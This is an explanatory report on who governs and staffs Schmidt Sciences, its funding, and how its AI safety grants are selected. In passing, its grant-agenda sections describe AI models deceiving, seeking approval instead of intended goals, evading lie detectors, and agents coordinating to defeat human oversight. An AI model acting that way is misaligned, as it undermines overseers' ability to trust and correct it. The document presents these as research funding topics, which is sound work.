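# Who Runs Schmidt Sciences: Its Founders, Staff and Grant Decisions

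## What is Schmidt Sciences, and who has legal authority over it?

Schmidt Sciences is a science philanthropy that Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded in 2024. Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011. His wife, Wendy, is president of the Schmidt Family Foundation, an older charity of the couple's. Schmidt Sciences funds researchers, most of them at universities, in five fields that it calls centers. Its *FAQs* list these as AI and advanced computing, astrophysics and space, biosciences, climate, and science systems. The AI center's Science of Trustworthy AI program funds technical research on the risks of advanced AI systems, and it is the main reason people in AI safety are interested in who runs Schmidt Sciences.

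### Origin in Schmidt Futures

Schmidt Sciences grew out of Schmidt Futures, an earlier initiative of the same two founders. A Schmidt Futures employee described it as a philanthropic initiative that "bets early on exceptional people" in a message that NYU ITP (2022), a graduate program at New York University, posted for its community. Science was one of several areas Schmidt Futures covered, and the programs under its name included a postdoctoral award for Israeli women in computing and engineering and Rise, a talent program for 15-to-17-year-olds.

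The Schmidts launched Schmidt Sciences in January 2024. In their launch statement on its website, they described it as a new charitable organization that "evolved from the core science work" of Schmidt Futures over the previous five years, with the computer scientist Stuart Feldman as its president. In the organization's *2025 Impact Report*, they listed the pursuit of "AI for good" first among several reasons for founding it.

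The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation (the Fund), which now owns Schmidt Sciences, was already financing Schmidt Futures programs before the Schmidt Sciences name was introduced. The Fund's *Return of Private Foundation* (2022), its tax return for 2021, lists Schmidt Futures as the contact for grant applications. It also lists Futures Action Network LLC, a company at the Fund's own address, as an independent contractor paid $11.0 million for work as "grant advisor". By 2024 the president of Schmidt Sciences was listed among the Fund's officers, which suggests that the reorganization brought at least part of the advisory work inside the foundation.

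### The chain from the company to the board

Schmidt Sciences, LLC is a limited liability company that describes itself as a subsidiary of the Fund and as a 501(c)(3) organization, after the section of the US tax code that exempts charities from income tax. Both descriptions can be true because US tax rules normally treat an LLC with a single owner as part of that owner. The company then shares its owner's exemption, and its income and spending go on its owner's return. Feldman's appearance on the Fund's return is consistent with that arrangement.

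The company is a separate legal person when it makes contracts. Schmidt Sciences' *Terms of Use* (2024) bind website visitors to an agreement with Schmidt Sciences LLC itself, under New York law.

The owner of an LLC decides who manages it and on what terms. The Fund owns Schmidt Sciences and acts through its board of directors, so the directors have final legal authority over Schmidt Sciences, including its budget, its choice of president and whether it continues to exist. They can delegate as much of this authority as they like. An LLC normally records such delegation in an operating agreement, which it does not have to publish, so outsiders cannot tell from the legal structure alone how large a grant the staff may approve without asking the board.

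Schmidt Sciences states on its website that its policy on overhead costs applies to any funding that it "recommends from any source". In that wording, the staff are advisers on money that another body pays out, much as Futures Action Network was in the 2021 return.

### What the law demands of a private foundation

Every 501(c)(3) charity is either a public charity or a private foundation, as the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, explains in its *Study on Donor Advised Funds and Supporting Organizations* (2007). The Fund is a private foundation, which usually gets its money from one person, family or company. Congress wrote a separate chapter of the tax code for private foundations in 1969, and three of their duties matter most here.

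The first is a minimum payout. According to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, a foundation must spend a set amount on charitable purposes each year or pay a 30% tax on the shortfall. A further tax of 100% follows if it does not make up the difference within 90 days of a notice from the agency. The amount is roughly 5% of the foundation's investments, and the Fund's 2021 return shows the sum worked through:

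- The Fund held an average of $1.270 billion in assets that it did not use directly for charity.
- It subtracted 1.5% as working cash, which left $1.251 billion.
- Five percent of that is $62.6 million. After a deduction for taxes and a small addition for returned grants, the Fund owed $61.2 million in charitable spending.
- It spent $62.5 million.

A foundation can carry forward spending above the minimum for five years. The Fund had $60.8 million of such credit from 2019 and 2020, so it could have spent almost nothing in 2021 without penalty. By 2024 the minimum no longer mattered in practice. The Fund disbursed nearly five times the required amount, which Granted AI, a company that sells grant-search tools, puts at $66.7 million based on that year's return. The rule sets how much a foundation must spend but leaves the choice of recipients to the board.

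The second matter is self-dealing, which covers dealings between a foundation and its insiders, whom the law calls disqualified persons. Section 4941 of the tax title of the U.S. Code (2014) taxes these dealings. Disqualified persons include large donors, the foundation's managers, their close relatives and companies in which these people hold large stakes. The Schmidts qualify on several grounds. Unless an exception applies, they may not buy property from the Fund, borrow from it or use its assets for their own benefit, even on terms that favor the Fund.

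On its 2021 annual return, the Fund answered questions about six kinds of dealing. It answered "no" to four, including sales, loans and transfers of assets to insiders. It answered "yes" to exchanging goods, services or facilities with a disqualified person and to paying such a person compensation or expenses, and stated that all of these acts fell within the legal exceptions. One exception covers reasonable pay for services that the foundation needs. A paid director's salary would be enough to explain the "yes" on compensation. The Fund's officer signed the answers under penalty of perjury, but an outside reader cannot audit them.

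Third, the law makes a foundation's finances public. A private foundation must file Form 990-PF every year, listing its directors, best-paid staff, investments and grants, and anyone may inspect it. The Fund also reported sending a copy to the attorney general of California, where it is registered. The IRS's *Governance and Related Topics* explains that a charity's original application for tax exemption is also open to inspection. The application must include the founding documents and any bylaws, so a reader who requested the Fund's could learn its board's original voting rules.

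Federal tax law does not require independent directors. In the same February 2008 guidance, the IRS states that tax law "generally does not mandate particular management structures", but it recommends much that the Fund does not do. The IRS says a board should include independent members, and people with family or business ties should not dominate it. It also warns that very small boards may represent too narrow an interest and lack needed skills. The IRS addresses the guidance first to public charities and asks private foundations to consider the same points.

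IRS staff have sometimes demanded more than the law requires. The IRS's *EO Determinations CPE-Governance* (2009), a training text, records a concern that letters ruling on exemption applications "sometimes insist" on an independent board. The IRS seems not to have demanded this of the Fund, whose exemption dates from 2014. The Fund's return for that year lists two board members, both Schmidts.

The tax code contains one independence test, which applies only to an "exempt operating foundation", a class that is exempt from the tax on investment income. According to FedLexGraph's *Chapter 42*, at least 75% of such a foundation's governing body must be people who are not disqualified individuals, and the foundation must also have ten years of public support. The Fund does not claim to be an operating foundation of any kind, and it paid about $1.3 million in tax on its investment income for 2021.

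### The board

The investigative news organization ProPublica collects the fund's tax returns from 2013 to 2024 on its page *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation*. In every year for which the page names officers, Eric Schmidt is president and director and Wendy Schmidt is director, and neither has taken pay.

Eric Braverman, the chief executive of Schmidt Futures, is listed as a third director alongside the two founders from 2019. The Fund paid him $554,010 that year, $580,800 in 2021, and nothing in 2022 or 2023. The 2021 return lists him as working 40 hours a week. According to the 2023 return, which gives no reason, his directorship ended in August 2023, about five months before Schmidt Sciences launched. While he was a director, someone outside the family had a formal vote, but the board was still not independent in the sense the IRS recommends, because he worked for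 the founders' own initiative and the two of them could outvote him.

The 2024 return lists only the two founders as directors. The other Fund-wide officers (a treasurer, two co-secretaries and a chief financial officer who left in September 2024) are not directors. A majority of two directors is both of them, so unless the bylaws provide otherwise, either founder can block a decision and no third person can break a tie.

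Grantable's profile of the Fund (2026), also an extract from the 2024 return, lists each Schmidt as spending an average of one hour a week as a director, the same as in 2021. This excludes any time either founder spends on the work of Schmidt Sciences in other roles. Eric Schmidt has at least one other role, as co-chair of AI2050, its fellowship program for AI researchers.

In April 2026, Grantable's profile still listed the 2024 return as the latest. The Fund filed its 2021 return on November 14, 2022, at the end of the legal extension. On the same timetable, it would file its 2025 return in mid-November 2026, and public databases often take weeks or months to add a filing. Any change to the board since the end of 2024 would therefore not yet appear in the returns in these databases.

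### The money

At the end of 2024 the Fund had assets of $1.59 billion. During the year it received $255.3 million in contributions and spent $315.9 million for charitable purposes. Of that spending, $244.1 million went to grants, in 379 awards by Grantable's count. The rest went to programs the Fund runs itself and to administration. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from ProPublica.

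| Year | Contributions received | Charitable disbursements | Assets at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 106.9 | 68.6 | 585.8 |
| 2020 | 335.3 | 50.1 | 1,055.7 |
| 2021 | 359.5 | 60.2 | 1,715.6 |
| 2022 | 23.3 | 160.4 | 1,117.7 |
| 2023 | 233.7 | 254.7 | 1,403.0 |
| 2024 | 255.3 | 315.9 | 1,589.5 |

New contributions in 2024 equaled about 81% of disbursements (255.3 divided by 315.9). If the gifts had stopped and the investments had earned nothing, the assets would have covered about five years of spending at the 2024 rate, or roughly four and a half after subtracting the Fund's $149 million of liabilities. Investment returns would extend that period, but the Fund could not sustain its present spending indefinitely on returns alone, because it would need to earn about 22% a year on its net assets.

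The 81% covers only one year, and gifts vary widely from year to year. In 2020 and 2021 they were at least six times disbursements, which built up the reserve. In 2022 they fell to $23.3 million while spending more than doubled. Over the six years, the Fund took in about $1.31 billion and disbursed about $910 million. The reserve can carry the Fund through a year or two of low gifts, but in the longer run, spending at the 2024 level depends on continued gifts.

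The foundation's money appears to come from the Schmidts. The 2021 return lists only the two of them as managers who had given more than 2% of all the contributions the foundation had ever received. It also reports that no new donor met the legal threshold for a "substantial contributor" that year. Granted AI, which searches other foundations' returns, finds one outside gift, $2 million from the Mastercard Impact Fund in 2023. That was less than 1% of the year's contributions, but the search misses gifts from individuals and companies. For 2024, ProPublica's summary gives the total received, $255.3 million, but doesn't name the donors. Their names should be in the schedule of contributors attached to the full return, which private foundations, unlike public charities, must make public. Without checking that schedule, one can only infer the founders' share of the 2024 total from earlier years.

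None of these sums is the budget of Schmidt Sciences. The Fund also houses the Special Competitive Studies Project, which makes recommendations on American competitiveness in AI and other technologies, and the officers on its 2024 return include the chief executives of that project and of two other ventures, Agog and SILC. Rise alone cost the Fund $10.4 million in 2021, about a sixth of its charitable disbursements. Some grants have no connection with science, such as the $10 million for the Obama Presidential Center and $3 million for a botanical garden in Santa Barbara on Granted AI's list for 2024. The sums could also be too low. If Schmidt Sciences recommends money "from any source", some of what it directs may come from accounts other than the Fund's and not appear on this return.

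## Who runs it day to day?

Stuart Feldman, the president of Schmidt Sciences, runs it day to day. Below him, each of the five centers has its own director. Feldman has no seat on the Fund's board.

### Stuart Feldman

Feldman is best known for writing Make, a tool for the Unix operating system. A large program consists of many files that depend on one another. When a programmer changes some of them, Make rebuilds only the parts of the program affected by the changes. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, gave Feldman its Software System Award in 2003, and he has also been its president. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Stuart Feldman* page, his academic work was in astrophysics and mathematics, and he has a doctorate from MIT. He managed research at IBM and engineering at Google before he became chief scientist of Schmidt Futures.

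The same page says he is now responsible for the "Scientific Knowledge programs", including fellowships, early-stage research projects and shared research platforms. Schmidt Futures had an area called Scientific Knowledge in 2020, so the wording probably predates Schmidt Sciences. The *Stuart Feldman* page from CITRIS, a technology research institute at the University of California, describes him as the head of Schmidt Sciences "at" the Fund, where he advises on scientific activities, arranges grants and plans new programs. In the 2025 impact report, he signed as both president and chief scientist.

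In late November 2026, Schmidt Sciences still listed Feldman as president. Its *News and Updates*, which runs to October 2026, announces no successor.

Feldman's fullest public account of his approach to funding is *Schmidt Futures* (Feldman, 2020), a set of slides he prepared for the National Academies in January 2020. He described "a mandate to take risks on people and their ideas" and a focus on "exceptional talent with limited track records". He presented this as a "risk transfer strategy" in which private money bears the cost if a project fails and the public gains if it succeeds. He also said that Schmidt Futures was still young and prepared to launch programs and revise them as it learned.

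Each science program was based on a thesis about what holds research back. Feldman argued that universities need to change to make the most of modern software and AI, and Schmidt Futures was backing five universities with different approaches. He thought that really new work goes undone because it is risky, so more than 20 small projects had seed money. The thesis that shared resources can have a huge impact led to programs for large-scale data storage and for labeling human cells.

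Feldman has kept to much of this since. In a letter in Schmidt Sciences' 2025 impact report, he locates "the most meaningful measure of progress" in "people and ideas" and writes of trusting researchers to choose questions that matter. He made a similar point in 2024, when he said the Polymath program, which funds professors who work across disciplines, aimed to let them "pursue what excites them".

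However, the researchers with "limited track records" have already done well in one field, and mostly lack a record in the unfamiliar fields that both the Polymath and postdoctoral programs encourage them to enter. According to the *Schmidt Sciences Polymath Program* announcement from CBMM, a brain-research center at MIT, Polymaths are professors within three years of getting tenure and come from the top 5% of applicants. In September 2026 Schmidt Sciences committed up to $20 million to eight of them, or up to $2.5 million each. The postdoctoral program is selective in a different way. Schmidt Science Fellows (2026) reports that 25 leading institutions nominated that year's fellows.

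### The five centers

Schmidt Sciences' *Team* page listed 47 people in February 2026, not counting Feldman. The table gives each center's heads and the number of staff listed under it, including the heads.

| Center | Heads | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI and advanced computing | Mark Greaves (executive director), Mike Belinsky (director) | 10 |
| Astrophysics and space | Pete Klupar (executive director), Arpita Roy (director) | 7 |
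| Biosciences | Andrea Hodgson (director) | 5 |
| Climate | Heidi Cullen (director), Balaji (climate lead) | 10 |
| Science systems | James Ricci (director) | 7 |

The other eight had no center beside their names. They included the director of communications, Carlie Wiener, and the director of delivery, Ken Knowlton.

Cullen is a climate scientist and former chief scientist of Climate Central, a nonprofit that researches and reports on climate change. Klupar is an engineer who was director of engineering at NASA's Ames Research Center. Roy is an astronomer who studies planets around other stars. Their center is unusual in employing a spacecraft chief engineer, John DiPalma. The Schmidts are paying for a space telescope and three ground observatories, which requires engineering as well as grantmaking.

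Hodgson's center funds work such as turning farm waste and other biomass into industrial raw materials. Ricci's center runs programs open to many disciplines, including the Polymaths and the Schmidt Science Fellows.

The division of work between Cullen and Balaji, who goes by one name, is less clear. In the November 2025 talk *Braver, Newer Science*, Mahesh (2025) listed Balaji as the contact for climate, although the contacts for biosciences and astrophysics were those centers' directors. In Schmidt Sciences' climate job posting, *Program Scientist*, the new hire reports to the "Climate Director", which is Cullen's title.

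Schmidt Sciences announced no change of center director between February and October 2026. The March announcement of the new fellows still quoted Ricci as director of science systems. Another director may have left without an announcement, since the organization's news page is mostly about grants.

### The AI Institute

The AI Institute is the staff group that runs the AI and advanced computing center. Schmidt Sciences also calls the group the "AI Center" and used both names in job postings in March 2026.

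Mark Greaves heads it. In 2026 he has been listed as executive director and as vice president. Executive director is better supported, since Schmidt Sciences' *Mark Greaves* page still used that title in June and the AI2050 website uses it too.

Greaves, who has a doctorate in philosophy, has spent much of his career managing research programs for the US government. At DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, he directed work on software agents, logistics and the semantic web, an effort to make web content readable by machines. He then led research teams at Vulcan, which managed the assets of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Before joining Schmidt Sciences, he was a senior AI leader in the national security directorate of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory.

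Belinsky comes from philanthropy and finance. According to SCAI's *Michael Belinsky* (2025) page, written for a conference on AI in Singapore, he supports the institute's strategy, management and program design. He was previously a principal at the Bridgespan Group, which advises foundations and nonprofits. He also co-founded Instiglio, where he led the team that designed India's first development impact bond, in which investors pay for a social program and get their money back if it produces results. His degrees are in economics, government and public policy, so the institute relies on Greaves and the scientists below him for technical judgment.

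A March 2026 job posting, Schmidt Sciences' *Senior Program Scientist, AI and Advanced Computing Institute* (2026), divides the institute's work into three areas:

- **AI for Science** covers the use of AI to generate hypotheses, run experiments and analyze data.
- **Science of AI** is about understanding and controlling AI systems, and includes both AI2050 and Science of Trustworthy AI.
- **Beneficial AI** covers AI's wider effects on people, with programs on the humanities and on the labor market.

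Some of the people who run these programs have fairly junior titles. Ryan Gajarawala, an associate, "runs the AI2050 initiative", including its strategy and selection, and helps with Science of Trustworthy AI, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Ryan Gajarawala* page. Gajarawala previously worked on cloud computing at Microsoft and on AI tools for climate work. Annie Snyder, another associate, runs AI at Work, the labor-market program. Before that, she built demonstrations of the risks of AI persuasion with FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Annie Snyder* page. Suhas Mahesh, who gave the November 2025 talk, is a physicist and program scientist who leads programs in AI for Science, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Suhas Mahesh* page. The February staff list includes Snyder but neither Gajarawala nor Mahesh. The list may be incomplete, or they may not have been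 on staff then.

The February list also has three visiting scientists in AI: Peter Hase, Olawale Salaudeen and Hale Sirin. Hase, an AI safety researcher, moved from his visiting post to full-time grantmaking in June 2026. For applicants to Schmidt Sciences' safety programs, this is probably the most important staff change of the year, because it gives the institute a permanent grantmaker who has done research in the field.

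### Who reports to whom, and what a program scientist does

Staff called program scientists turn a center's broad goals into specific funding programs. For example, Schmidt Sciences advertised for one at its climate center to carry out "all aspects of strategic grantmaking" for its work on carbon. The job includes leading a virtual institute, the organization's term for a network of research teams in different places that take different approaches to one problem.

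In June, Schmidt Sciences (2026) advertised for a climate associate who would report to a senior program scientist. The duties include organizing application materials, coordinating reviews, arranging reviewers' contracts and checking that grantees meet their deadlines. Separate "delivery" staff handle award records and payments. The virtual institute for carbon expects to have about ten five-year projects at a time, so much of the associate's job is managing grants after the award.

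The senior program scientist in the AI Institute has a broader job. In the March posting, Schmidt Sciences tells candidates that it "is not a traditional research or industry role". The scientist is expected to provide technical leadership and manage staff across the institute, help design multiyear research agendas, and advance the field by funding other people's research, organizing meetings and supporting the development of scientific instruments. Schmidt Sciences asks for an advanced degree focused on AI and at least ten years' experience in the field. It says it wants the institute to become the "premier funder of AI scientific research globally".

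The institute seems to have been short of program scientists in February 2026, when none of the ten staff listed under AI had that title, though two people of that rank or higher were listed without a center. Schmidt Sciences has since tried to fill at least the senior post. It has also advertised a Washington-based job for a specialist on AI agents, titled *Program Scientist, Agents*.

The senior program scientist reports to "the Director of the AI Institute", which could mean either Belinsky or Greaves. Belinsky's 2025 title, "Director, AI Institute", matches exactly. But the senior program scientist is also supposed to help "the Institute lead" set the institute's scientific and technical direction, and that sounds more like Greaves. Greaves presumably reports to Feldman.

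Fellows in residence report to the same director. Schmidt Sciences created this post for people who have recently finished a PhD in AI or computer science, and planned to hire up to four in 2026. Fellows stay for 12 to 18 months and may keep an existing university appointment if it creates no conflict of interest. They spend about half their time on their own project, agreed before they arrive, and can apply for up to $50,000 in computing credits and another $50,000 for workshops. They spend the other half working for the institute, including assessing research proposals and helping to design new programs. A fellow can also advise on a series of small grants, but Schmidt Sciences makes the final decisions.

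These temporary researchers can still influence what the institute looks into. In October 2025 Schmidt Sciences named communication between AI agents as one of five subjects it most wanted fellows to work on. By March 2026 the institute was exploring a program on it. In September, Sirin and two university researchers published a piece on agents that evolve their own languages. It isn't clear who first proposed the subject, but a researcher who spends a year there on a topic the institute is considering is well placed to shape the program that follows.

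### Pay

The Fund's 2024 tax return lists pay of $683,667 for Feldman and $452,088 for Greaves. The foundation therefore pays both men.

For more junior jobs, the best evidence of pay is the ranges in job postings. The range for the senior program scientist comes from Schmidt Sciences' *Senior Program Scientist* listing. All the jobs in the table are in New York.

| Post | Advertised yearly salary |
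|---|---|
| Senior program scientist, AI | $300,000 to $325,000 |
| Communications manager, AI | $150,000 to $180,000 |
| Fellow in residence, AI | $150,000 |
| Associate, climate | $120,000 to $150,000 |

At $300,000 or more, the senior AI post pays better than most university professorships, though leading AI companies often offer experienced researchers far more.

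## How are its AI grants chosen?

Schmidt Sciences looks for grant opportunities itself and accepts proposals only in response to its calls. The two main routes to an AI grant are being nominated for an AI2050 fellowship and answering an open call, such as the one for the Science of Trustworthy AI program. The AI Institute also makes some "strategic grants", according to Schmidt Sciences' job posting *Associate, AI2050*, which does not explain how staff choose them.

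### AI2050: closed nomination

AI2050 funds individual researchers whose work could help AI turn out well for society by 2050. It began in February 2022 with a commitment of $125 million over five years from Eric and Wendy Schmidt, according to CHAI's *Schmidt Futures Launches AI2050 to Protect Our Human Future* (2022). Eric Schmidt and James Manyika conceived the program and co-chair it. *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows* (Moore and Halpern, 2026) still described them as co-chairs at the end of October 2026. When AI2050 began, Manyika had been an unpaid senior adviser to Schmidt Futures for about three years, according to Schmidt Futures.

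Each fellow works on one or more items from a list of "hard problems". Manyika (2023), in *Working List of Hard Problems in AI*, sets out ten of them under four headings:

- **Capabilities:** overcoming the technical limits of current AI, making systems safe and reliable, and keeping much more powerful systems under control and aligned with human aims.
- **Impact:** using AI on problems such as disease and climate change, handling its economic effects, and giving people and countries outside the leading developers a part in it.
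- **Responsibility:** deploying AI responsibly in different settings, and managing misuse and competition between countries and companies.
- **Co-evolution:** adapting governments and other institutions to AI, and working out what it means to be human once people no longer need to strive for a living.

The program uses the list to guide its spending, but very little falls outside it. The 2023 fellows included a professor of art and a chemist working on drug discovery in Africa. The 2026 fellows included Andrea Bajcsy, who works on steering robots away from unsafe behavior, and Bernhard Schölkopf, who will build models that learn cause and effect by experimenting, according to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. Most fellows are professors, but two run AI safety nonprofits, Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety) and Adam Gleave (FAR.AI). Many other researchers would also fit such a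 broad list, so who becomes a fellow depends on who makes the nominations and selections.

Schmidt Sciences has published almost nothing about who nominates fellows. At the launch, Schmidt Futures promised to share its "nomination approach" in the coming months. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* now says that both the senior and the early-career fellowships use closed nominations and have no application. It doesn't say who the nominators are, how many there are, or whether staff, co-chairs and current fellows may nominate. For its postdoctoral program, the organization does report how many institutions nominated the fellows.

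Schmidt Futures also planned an "expert group" for AI2050. It first invited contributors to an issue of the journal *Daedalus* that Manyika was editing and people who had helped with the list of hard problems. The group was meant to help "surface and support" the work of the program and its fellows, a role that could have included suggesting candidates. Schmidt Sciences does not mention the group in its current introduction to AI2050, which lists Wendy Schmidt, the co-chairs and four staff members.

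The job posting for the AI2050 associate gives the fullest account of selection. The associate manages the process for both fellowships and works with the director of the AI Institute to assess "candidates and proposals", carry out diligence and coordinate expert reviews. Nominees must therefore write a proposal at some stage, even though nobody can apply. After approval, the associate works with the manager of delivery and grantee affairs to make the grant. Schmidt Sciences doesn't say in the posting who approves the grants.

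The posting also mentions a "review committee", whose stated task is to evaluate new opportunities for the program's future direction. The committee may have no part in choosing fellows.

The co-chairs most clearly influence the program's themes. Manyika compiled the list of hard problems, drawing on both co-chairs' earlier projects and on conversations with AI researchers. Schmidt Futures said at the launch that it would update the list often, but the current version dates from June 2023. Schmidt Sciences has not said whether the co-chairs pick the fellows, approve a list that staff draw up, or stay out of selection.

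### The AI2050 fellows and their funding

The 2026 cohort has 28 fellows, six senior and 22 early-career. They will share up to $16 million over three years, according to *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows* (Kohlhaas, 2026). Schmidt Sciences generally reserves five senior and 15 early-career awards a year and adds more when it finds the pool "extraordinary". It has named more than 20 fellows in every year since the first, so whoever approves the awards has some freedom to decide how many to give as well as who receives them.

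In 2022, Schmidt Futures (2022) promised up to $4 million to the first 15 early-career fellows. In 2023, seven senior fellows were to get up to $7 million, according to Schmidt Futures. That year's 19 early-career fellows were to get up to $5.5 million, with a limit of $300,000 each over two years, according to Schmidt Sciences (2024). Schmidt Sciences (2024) announced up to $12 million for the 25 fellows of 2024. The 28 fellows of 2025 were to get more than $18 million, according to the Kempner Institute's *Schmidt Sciences Awards Early Career Fellowships to Michael Albergo, Melanie Weber* (2025).

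Including the 2026 awards, these sums total about $62.5 million, half of the $125 million the founders committed for the five years ending in February 2027. The total excludes funding for the first five senior fellows, the program's running costs and the extra money fellows can get for collaborations and computing. Unless those amounts are large, the program will have announced much less than the founders committed.

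### Science of Trustworthy AI: the open call

Anyone at an eligible institution could answer the 2026 request for proposals for Science of Trustworthy AI. Schmidt Sciences set a deadline of May 17 and promised decisions in the summer. It offered up to $1 million for Tier 1 projects and $1 million to $5 million or more for Tier 2 projects, with both lasting one to three years. It said it was most interested in ambitious Tier 2 proposals.

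These sums are large compared with the program's earlier grants, judging by the one recent award with a published amount. Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) reports a $300,000 grant from the 2025 round to Aylin Caliskan, who studies whether language models reason toward conclusions they favor, as people do. In February 2025 Schmidt Sciences announced the first awards from AI Safety Science, a program led by Mike Belinsky that seems to be the forerunner of this one.

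The call rests on a research agenda, Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI*. Its central concern is misalignment, which occurs when an AI system steers toward something other than what people intended. The agenda has three aims:

1. **Explain and forecast misalignment.** Researchers would study why models that behave well in training fail under new conditions. For example, a model trained to be helpful may learn to seek users' approval instead.
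2. **Develop measurements and remedies that generalize.** This covers safety tests that measure what they are supposed to measure and predict behavior in real use. It also covers training methods that change what a model learns, and not just what it says.
3. **Oversee systems that outperform their supervisors, and address the risks of many AI agents interacting.** One such risk is that agents learn to coordinate in ways that defeat human oversight.

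Schmidt Sciences welcomes proposals that don't exactly match any of the agenda's questions, as long as they advance the objective of the relevant part. It excludes research aimed at advocating particular policies or laws.

Experts from "academia, industry, and nonprofits" informed the agenda, but its introduction doesn't name them. The agenda cites work by "Salaudeen et al." on the validity of evaluations. The lead author is probably Olawale Salaudeen, a visiting scientist at the AI Institute, so at least some of the thinking behind the agenda may have come from inside the institute.

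### One proposal, step by step

Suppose researchers at a Canadian and an American university want $1.8 million over three years to study "lie detectors" for AI models. These detectors look for signs that a model is stating something it represents internally as false. The researchers want to know whether a detector still works after someone trains a model to evade it.

The budget puts the project in Tier 2. The team applies through SurveyMonkey Apply, the site Schmidt Sciences named when it advertised the call on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The team may draft the text with AI but remains responsible for its accuracy. Schmidt Sciences does not accept letters of support. The team can request either money for computing or time on Schmidt Sciences' own machines.

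Staff and external reviewers then judge the proposal "holistically" on six criteria. These are the same for both tiers, but Tier 2 proposals are held to a higher standard.

| Criterion | What reviewers ask | What this team would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| Research agenda fit | Does it engage with the intention behind the agenda's questions? | That it addresses the agenda's call for tests that stay valid when someone tries to beat them |
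| Scientific quality and rigor | Is it sound, and will the results generalize? | That the findings will hold for more than one detector and one model |
| Potential impact | Would success advance the science and plausibly reduce risk? | How a developer would use the result in deciding whether to release a model |
| Feasibility and scope | Does the project suit its budget and length? | That the planned experiments fit into three years |
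| Team expertise | Does the team have the skills and enough time? | That the study is a primary focus for the lead researcher, which gets priority in Tier 2 |
| Cost effectiveness | Is the budget reasonable and well justified? | Why it needs the salaries and computing it lists |

Schmidt Sciences also lists common reasons why proposals fail. The biggest concern for this team is offering tools and tests "without a credible validity argument". The team would have to explain why its detector measures lying and not, say, the model's uncertainty. Proposals also fail when they lack a core focus, describe their methods vaguely, or omit what would change if the project succeeded and what researchers would learn if it failed.

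The Canadian-American partnership should help, because Schmidt Sciences states in its call that it prefers collaborations among several lead researchers and labs. According to the program's FAQ, though, collaboration between institutions is welcome but not required.

Selection seems to have more than one stage, since an applicant without charitable status has until "the final stage of project selection" to get it. Schmidt Sciences has not described the stages, given weights for the criteria, or said what happens when staff and outside reviewers disagree.

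Schmidt Sciences seems not to have announced the 2026 results by early December, months after the promised date, though applicants may have heard privately. Its *Awardees* page lists recipients by name and program, and already includes Maksym Andriushchenko under Science of Trustworthy AI. He also became an AI2050 fellow in October 2026. An open-call grant may therefore bring a researcher to the attention of AI2050's nominators, though a single case is weak evidence.

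### From approval to payment

If the team's application succeeds, the Canadian university, as lead institution, must first pass a check that it is equivalent to an American public charity. Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* says that Schmidt Sciences pays an outside service, NGOSource, to do the check, which can take up to 90 days. The Canadian university would then normally receive all the money and pass on the American partner's share.

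Schmidt Sciences pays indirect costs only if the award agreement expressly allows them, and it normally caps them at 10% of the award. Indirect costs are expenses, such as buildings and administration, that a university cannot assign to a single project. The 2026 call allows them up to that cap, so the team could spend at most $180,000 of its $1.8 million on them. A university with higher overhead would have to cover the difference itself.

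Schmidt Sciences prefers to give money as gifts rather than grants. A gift needs only a simple letter and usually involves less reporting, while a grant requires an agreement signed by both sides, covering matters such as intellectual property and which country's law applies. Schmidt Sciences will consider a grant if a gift would not reduce the university's paperwork.

Although the money is a gift, the payment schedule gives staff a good deal of control. Schmidt Sciences pays for large multiyear projects in one-year installments. If the installments were equal, the detector team would get $600,000 at first. Staff would in effect decide on the project three times, because the second and third payments would depend on the team's progress toward the goals in its proposal, as described in its yearly narrative and financial reports. Schmidt Sciences can pay several years at once if a university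 must have a postdoc's full salary in hand before hiring.

### AI tools in review and a limit on proposals

On September 2, 2026, Schmidt Sciences published a policy that allows it to use AI tools in the "administration, analysis, and evaluation" of proposals. It says it allows this because it reviews thousands of proposals each year (Schmidt Sciences, 2026). Staff and reviewers may not put confidential proposals into public tools that could keep the text, train on it or disclose it to others. They may use enterprise tools whose suppliers commit not to train external models on the material.

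The policy is fairly detailed about protecting applicants' confidentiality but much less specific about how the tools affect decisions. It doesn't state whether a person reads every proposal, how much an AI assessment counts or whether applicants will learn of it. The organization's own research agenda treats the reliability of AI judges as an open question, including whether they have biases like those of human judges and which designs remain reliable when several evaluators make the same mistake.

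The same policy limits each lead researcher to two new proposals per open call in a calendar year, to address "concerns about inundation". In the spring, applicants to Science of Trustworthy AI could submit several proposals to each tier.

### A call with shared decisions

In summer 2026 Schmidt Sciences joined four other funders in a call for research on the risks that arise when many AI agents, working for different people or companies, interact. The others were the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind, Google.org (Google's philanthropic arm) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* offers one- or two-year grants in two tiers, one of up to $300,000 and the other of $300,000 to $1 million. Applications closed on August 8, and decisions were due in the autumn.

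Schmidt Sciences manages the call's operations, and its influence shows in the eight criteria, six of which closely follow those of Science of Trustworthy AI. A seventh is whether commercial interests would be unlikely to solve the problem without philanthropic help. The last allows each funder to add its own conditions. The partners had more influence on the call's subject. The Cooperative AI Foundation says three papers inspired it, one each from the foundation, Google DeepMind and ARIA.

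The five funders consider applications jointly, and a "specific party or parties" then pays for each selected project. Schmidt Sciences' 10% cap on indirect costs applies only to the projects it funds, which suggests that the funders share the review but each controls its own money. The published rules don't specify whether all five must agree to a project or only those paying for it.

Schmidt Sciences has less visible influence over the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems follow human intent. The British government's AI Security Institute set up the fund and announced its first 60 awards. Schmidt Sciences is one of many backers, alongside Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The announcement suggests that the institute runs the selection, but it is unclear what say the backers have.

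### Who advises and who approves

Several groups outside the regular staff have a part in the AI grants, but none clearly has the final say over Schmidt Sciences' money.

| Group | What is public about its members | Advises or decides? |
|---|---|---|
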